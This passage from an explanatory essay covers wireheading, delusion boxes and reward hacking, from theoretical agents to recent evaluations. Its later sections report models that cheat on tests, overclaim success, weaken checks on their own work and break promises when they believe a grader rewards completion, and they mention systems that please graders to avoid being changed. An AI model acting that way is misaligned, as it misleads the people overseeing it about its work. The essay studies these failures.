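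But Dewey's probabilities depend on the history, and the agent's actions help to determine the history. *Value learners & wireheading* discusses a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks the customer wants it at work with probability 2/3 and at home with probability 1/3, and that a message will settle the question. The drone can always reach the home, but it reaches the workplace only 60 percent of the time. If it waits for the message and obeys it, its expected utility is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1, or about 0.73. If its learning rule accepts any message as evidence, it can instead write the message itself, become certain that the customer wants the sandwich at home, and expect a utility of 1.

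A better learning rule would ignore messages that the drone had written. Forging a message would then leave the probabilities unchanged, and the drone could achieve at most 0.4 afterward, so it would wait for the real message. Whether Dewey's agent is safe from self-deception therefore depends on how the designers specify P(U | h), which requires them to define what counts as evidence of their values instead of defining the values directly.

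*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) gives conditions under which agents that learn their values have an incentive to steer which values they learn, and an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids this incentive.

### Forbidding evidence that is too good

Everitt and Hutter turned a version of Armstrong's idea into a rule that an agent can apply to its own beliefs. In their setting, a person judges the state of the world and sends a reward equal to its true utility. A delusion box may change the reward before the agent receives it. The agent treats the reward as evidence about the person's utility function instead of maximising the reward directly. Everitt and Hutter call this value reinforcement learning.

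Defining utility on the world isn't enough by itself, as the example of a chess program shows. The program can reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions.

| Utility function | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants the program to win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The person wants the program to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

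Suppose the program loses and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the second utility function assigns a utility of 1 to losing, so the program becomes certain that the person wanted it to lose. Losing is then worth 1 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the program loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that this kind of agent always values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

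Their solution restricts the agent's actions. The agent has one set of beliefs about which rewards it will see and another about what the person values. It may take an action only if both sets give the same probability to every reward in every state that might result. If the program rigs its sensor after losing, it is certain to see a reward of 1, but its beliefs about what the person values give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. If the program loses without rigging the sensor, the expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

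The rule depends only on whether the agent can predict its evidence better than it should be able to, so nobody has to list the ways the agent might tamper with its sensor. The agent can still learn, because the rule limits what it expects to believe on average, not what it comes to believe after seeing the actual reward. In Everitt and Hutter's example, your belief about whether there is milk in the fridge should change when you see the milk, not when you decide to open the door.

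Under this rule, the agent's values provably depend on the state of the world and on the agent's present beliefs about the person, so it gains nothing from rigging the reward. In a tiny simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings, a reward-maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor that showed the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only among permitted states, and with most settings of the simulation, every permitted state had an unrigged sensor. The simulation mainly confirms the algebra.

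The rule allows some false rewards. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the program may fix its sensor at 0 there. It has no reason to, but the rule doesn't stop it from doing so by accident.

The assumptions are more restrictive. The proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. The two sets of beliefs must also agree whenever the sensor is accurate, so the designers need some states in which they are sure that the sensor is working. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to calibrate beliefs about ten utility functions. If the agent considers the possibility that the person values whatever the sensor shows, no reward, accurate or rigged, can be evidence against that possibility. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such utility functions might have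 too little prior weight to matter, but they don't prove it.

### Where the feedback comes from

Another remedy is to change where the agent gets its information about each state. *Embedded Agency* describes a 2017 analysis by Everitt and colleagues of reward channels that may be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the value of a state only from the reward it receives there. If the sensor in that state is broken, the agent can overrate the state and get no feedback that corrects the error. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent gets information about a state from other states, so it can learn the correct values even though some of the feedback is corrupt.

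Suppose the parcel robot finds a cupboard in which its sensor always shows a reward of 1. If the robot learns only from the rewards its sensor shows at each place it visits, the cupboard looks like the best place in the building. But if people at the front desk, in the post room and in room 12 each report that the cupboard is worth 0, the robot can weigh three reports against one and conclude that its sensor is faulty there. This assumes that most reports are honest and that the robot hasn't influenced the people who make them.

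An agent whose utility correctly depends on what people want might also change what they want. The survey describes a hypothetical drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent trying to satisfy human preferences could have a reason to hand it out, because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's model-based utility doesn't prevent this, since the agent's model is accurate and people really do want the drug.

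Hibbard later addressed this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with a utility function that evaluates the world at one time by the values people hold at another. If the agent uses the values people had before it acted, it gains nothing by giving them the drug, because those people didn't want it. However, if the designers fix the earlier date permanently, the agent will also ignore it when people later change their minds on their own.

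## Whether trained systems become goal-seekers or prediction-seekers

The agents in the previous sections maximise a utility function that somebody has written down. For a language model, developers instead write a scoring function, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model need not pursue a high score, and may not even receive the score as input. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward in each observation, whereas a language model's training algorithm normally uses the score only to change the parameters. Knowing what would maximise the score is therefore not enough to predict what the trained model will try to do.

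### Whether training on reward produces a reward-seeker

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems that care mainly about reward. Suppose people train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as those that recognise rubbish and those that move the arm. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button when it later learns what the button does, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not its decisions about buttons. An intelligent robot would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses to change its utility function for the same reason.

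Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things.

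Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but thinks this has no practical relevance, because he knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI as it becomes more intelligent.

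Turner later added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without modelling the consequences of that behaviour. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. That reply is most convincing for systems that plan. A program that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction seeks reward by construction, much as AIXI does.

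Language models raise another difficulty. Turner's robot learns to deal with rubbish before it knows anything about reward, but a language model has already read about rewards, tests and graders by the time reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen reasoning about them from the start. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. His argument refutes the inference that a system must pursue reward because training used reward, but it leaves open whether a particular system does.

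### Prediction from fixed data

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because its own actions can make its next input easier to guess. A language model in the first stage of its training cannot do this. It predicts the next word of texts that people have already written, and its guess changes neither that word nor any later text in the collection, so it can improve its score only by predicting better. Berseth and colleagues' surprise-minimising agents, by contrast, could change the game states that they were trained to keep familiar.

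A predictor can manipulate its data when its predictions influence what it will have to predict later. Training can favour this manipulation only if the later results count towards the score. Normally, predictors must also be selected by their results over a period long enough for the manipulation to improve those results.

Suppose the traffic forecaster at the road junction shows drivers a new forecast every minute and usually makes six mistakes an hour. If it falsely announces gridlock, drivers stay away, and it can correctly forecast an empty road for the rest of the hour. It then makes one mistake that hour instead of six. A training algorithm that corrects each forecast by its own error will discourage the false announcement, because that forecast was wrong. An algorithm that compares forecasters by their total mistakes per hour and copies the best one will favour it.

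Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say that an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner would still not learn it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They mainly compared ordinary learners with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of learners from the best 20 percent and randomly varies the learning settings of all of them.

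In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero. Forecasting zero for both gives the lowest error at the current step, but if the forecast for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero at the next step. If each number otherwise has a variance of 1, always forecasting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number reduces this to about 1.25 from the second step onwards. Ordinary learners almost never did this, but learners in large populations often did.

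The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Krueger and colleagues set their agents to give no weight to future reward, so they expected the agents to defect. Agents from population-based training often cooperated instead. Q-learning, a common algorithm that involves no selection among learners, also cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so its data mostly showed cooperation following cooperation, which pays 0, and defection following defection, which pays −1/2. From this it could learn that cooperating was about as good as defecting, although defecting pays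 more at any given step. A learner can therefore come to exploit its influence on later data even when its designers give future reward no weight.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to reduce manipulation by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the data easier passed the benefit on to the next one. Rotation brought manipulation close to the level seen in ordinary learners in both tests, although in small populations with very frequent selection, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

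The remedy failed in a third experiment, a simulated news service. The learner predicted which type of article each user would click on. Displaying an article increased that type of user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. In 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy exceeded 60 percent, so apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence. The experiment shows that changing the training method can make a predictor exploit its influence on users. Krueger and colleagues built that influence into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how much influence real news services have.

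In a more recent case, training data shifted without any sign of such an incentive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring system gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on that model's outputs, and they kept mentioning creatures too. The outputs changed the data for later models, but nothing in the account suggests that a model mentioned goblins to make later text easier to predict. Retraining on a system's outputs can be enough to cause drift, but the system has an incentive to cause it only if the drift improves its score.

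### The case for a predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose deliberately separating prediction from action by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to help with scientific research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist in building more intelligent systems safely.

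Two of the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues propose address the conditions under which predictors manipulate their data. They would fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. They would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. For example, a published election forecast might come true because it influenced voters, but a forecast of how people would vote if nobody saw any forecast cannot become more accurate in this way. Bengio and colleagues add that their training objective has a single optimal solution, and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. In their view, present systems instead tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

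These imagined-world predictions would be hard to check. Once drivers have read the forecast at the junction, nobody can observe the traffic that would have occurred without it. Developers could test the system on past data or withhold some of its forecasts. But if they kept whichever version's published forecasts came true most often, they would bring back the kind of selection that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to manipulate their data. The safeguard therefore has to cover how developers choose between versions as well as how they train them.

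It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that a model that predicts a grandmaster's chess moves can play chess if somebody plays the moves it predicts. Bengio and colleagues intend their system to help design experiments and to decide whether other systems' actions may go ahead, so its answers will have consequences. They would add a second copy of the system to block answers that might influence the world in unethical ways. This precaution seems sensible, but it means that safety depends partly on the safeguards around the predictor.

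Bengio and colleagues want to avoid agents partly because of a result that seizing the reward mechanism and preserving oneself is, where feasible, the best strategy for maximising reward. If Turner is right, a trained agent may have no reason to follow that strategy. But they also worry that an agent might learn a goal that matches its training score on the training examples and departs from it later. Turner's argument doesn't remove this worry, because a robot that has learned to seek red objects is such an agent.

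### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Researchers also use "self-delusion" for a different fault, which arises when a predictor chooses actions by imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told the prize's location always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices but not what the expert knew. In these records, the box the expert opened always contained the prize.

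The model now has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. It then treats its choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues solve this by having the model treat its own actions as interventions. The model should learn only from what its action brings about, because the choice itself is no evidence about facts that were hidden from it.

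Ortega and colleagues also describe a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in the records chooses the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. At first, the model considers each machine equally likely to be the best. Suppose it tries the third machine and wins nothing. Its credence that the third machine is the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice alone raises its credence to 60 percent, and the loss lowers it only to 33, which is still higher than before it played. In the three sample games shown, a model making this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two, while a model that treated its actions as interventions found the best machine in all three.

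The parcel robot's self-delusion is almost the reverse of the slot-machine player's, because the robot knows that it forged the receipt and gains utility from doing so, whereas the player gains nothing from its false belief. A better understanding of its own actions would correct the player's belief, but would only help the robot forge more reliably.

Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues found that retraining can also remove them if the data include the results of the model's actions. In their padlock game, a player flips 15 switches one at a time to match a secret code. The first ten digits are always the same and the last five vary. A small model learned from experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the first ten digits but had to guess the last five, and it predicted that its guesses would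 be as reliable as the experts' moves.

Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, with each unsuccessful attempt labelled as a failure. Their measure of delusion, which compares the probability the model assigns to the lock being open with the true probability, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's estimates became much more realistic, but it played only slightly better, opening the lock in about 17 percent of games compared with 16 percent before.

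### How a predictor can become a goal-seeker

Douglas and colleagues also show how training can turn a predictor into something that behaves like a goal-seeking agent. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses, so the best strategy is to choose a diamond every round.

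A model learns from players who choose at random, and a user then asks it for the moves of a winner. Only a third of the random winners started with a diamond, because most players who did so spoiled their chances later. The model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining rounds perfectly. If the developers then retrain the model on only the games it wins, the odds of a diamond opening double each time they do this, because the model wins twice as often after a diamond as after a heart. The probability of a diamond opening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

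Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal strategy in a certain class of finite games, if the original players had a nonzero probability of taking each action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

This works even if the model has no goal of winning, because the developers' filter supplies the goal. The same process will favour forgery if the filter cannot detect it. Suppose a model forges its result in one attempt out of 1,000, that forgeries always pass the developers' check, and that honest attempts pass half the time. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of a forgery, so after ten rounds the model forges about half of its results. It then behaves like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, without any calculation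 about shortcuts.

### Systems that pass the check without doing the task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, includes a simple version of the delusion box. The agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also make dry plants look watered. Suppose it gets one point per step for each plant that looks watered, and by working hard it can keep seven out of ten plants watered. Making all ten look watered earns ten points per step, so training on this score favours letting the plants dry out.

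Rogero recounts an early case in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. The claw altered the observer's view of the ball rather than its own. In trained systems, a person or a program usually inspects some evidence of success and gives a score. The inspector then serves as the goal-seeking agent's function g, and the system can gain by altering what the inspector receives. The parcel robot would do the same if it sent its manager a false photograph of room 12.

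Recent systems have cheated on programming tasks, where automatic tests often decide whether they have succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

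| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 percent confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | More than 270 | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, although both describe the same attempts. The model looks far more capable if the goal is the test result than if the goal is to get the task done. METR says its prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

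When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts that the goal-seeking agent forges more readily as the honest work gets longer or less likely to succeed. Long tasks are usually also hard, so METR's figures cannot separate the two effects. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved honestly on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

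Other evidence in Rogero's survey suggests that the problem is common. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark, and the reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. The research group Transluce studied coding sessions with real users and found that models often claimed more success than they had achieved or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

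### A goal or a habit

A system that cheats out of habit repeats whatever has passed similar checks before. If the system's goal is to pass the check, it will also look for ways to pass in unfamiliar situations, and it will change its behaviour if it learns that the check has changed. The forged-results example shows that selection can produce frequent cheating without such a goal, so frequent cheating is poor evidence of one.

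A system's behavior when a familiar method fails is more informative. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which usually found their tricks by accident, with recent ones that often reason about how people will evaluate them. Rogero describes models that looked for another way to get the answers when developers blocked the first. He also cites METR's tests from 2025, in which a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts at one task. It cheated just as often when the instructions asked it not to, and in 95 percent of attempts when they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. A fixed trick would not explain why models looked for another way to get the answers, although a very general habit of looking for the answer might.

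The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. They tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, would change its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other read that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership valued completing tasks. The documents contrasted the two because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that its users wanted the same thing, and change its behaviour to please them.

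Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
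|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model with a fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have had similar percentages in both columns. Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, but only doubled them in the early version. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training.

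Training a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Reversing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. Learning to exploit tests may therefore make a model more sensitive in general to whatever a grader rewards.

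These results count against the view that trained systems only repeat tricks they have already learned, but they are compatible with part of Turner's position. In a later comment, posted as TurnTrout, he grants that such models "kinda" optimise for reward, but says they optimise for something like passing the tests. That would make them less like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent and more like their goal-seeking agent, which pursues a positive result on a particular test rather than a reward signal, and such a system could still pass the test without doing the intended task.

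The promise experiment does not settle whether the model prefers a false success to a real one, because the model that broke its promise really completed the task. Turner's essay suggests a stricter test by defining a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Ordinary cases of cheating do not offer this choice, since an honest solution would also have passed and the model may have been unable to find one. The test would have to offer the model a real solution that it knows the grader will reject and a false one that it knows the grader will accept.

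Models that choose the false solution might do so for different reasons. Højmark and colleagues note that one system may value a grader's approval for its own sake, while another may seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their measure does not distinguish these systems, which would behave alike as long as a grader was watching. If graders could no longer affect the second system, it would have no reason to keep satisfying them.

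A trained system may also lack a single goal, unlike the theory's universal agent, which applies the same utility function to every history. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code but follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation. Present evidence suggests that some models, on tasks that resemble their training, act as if they had a goal defined on what the grader sees. It does not show that they carry this goal into everything else they do.
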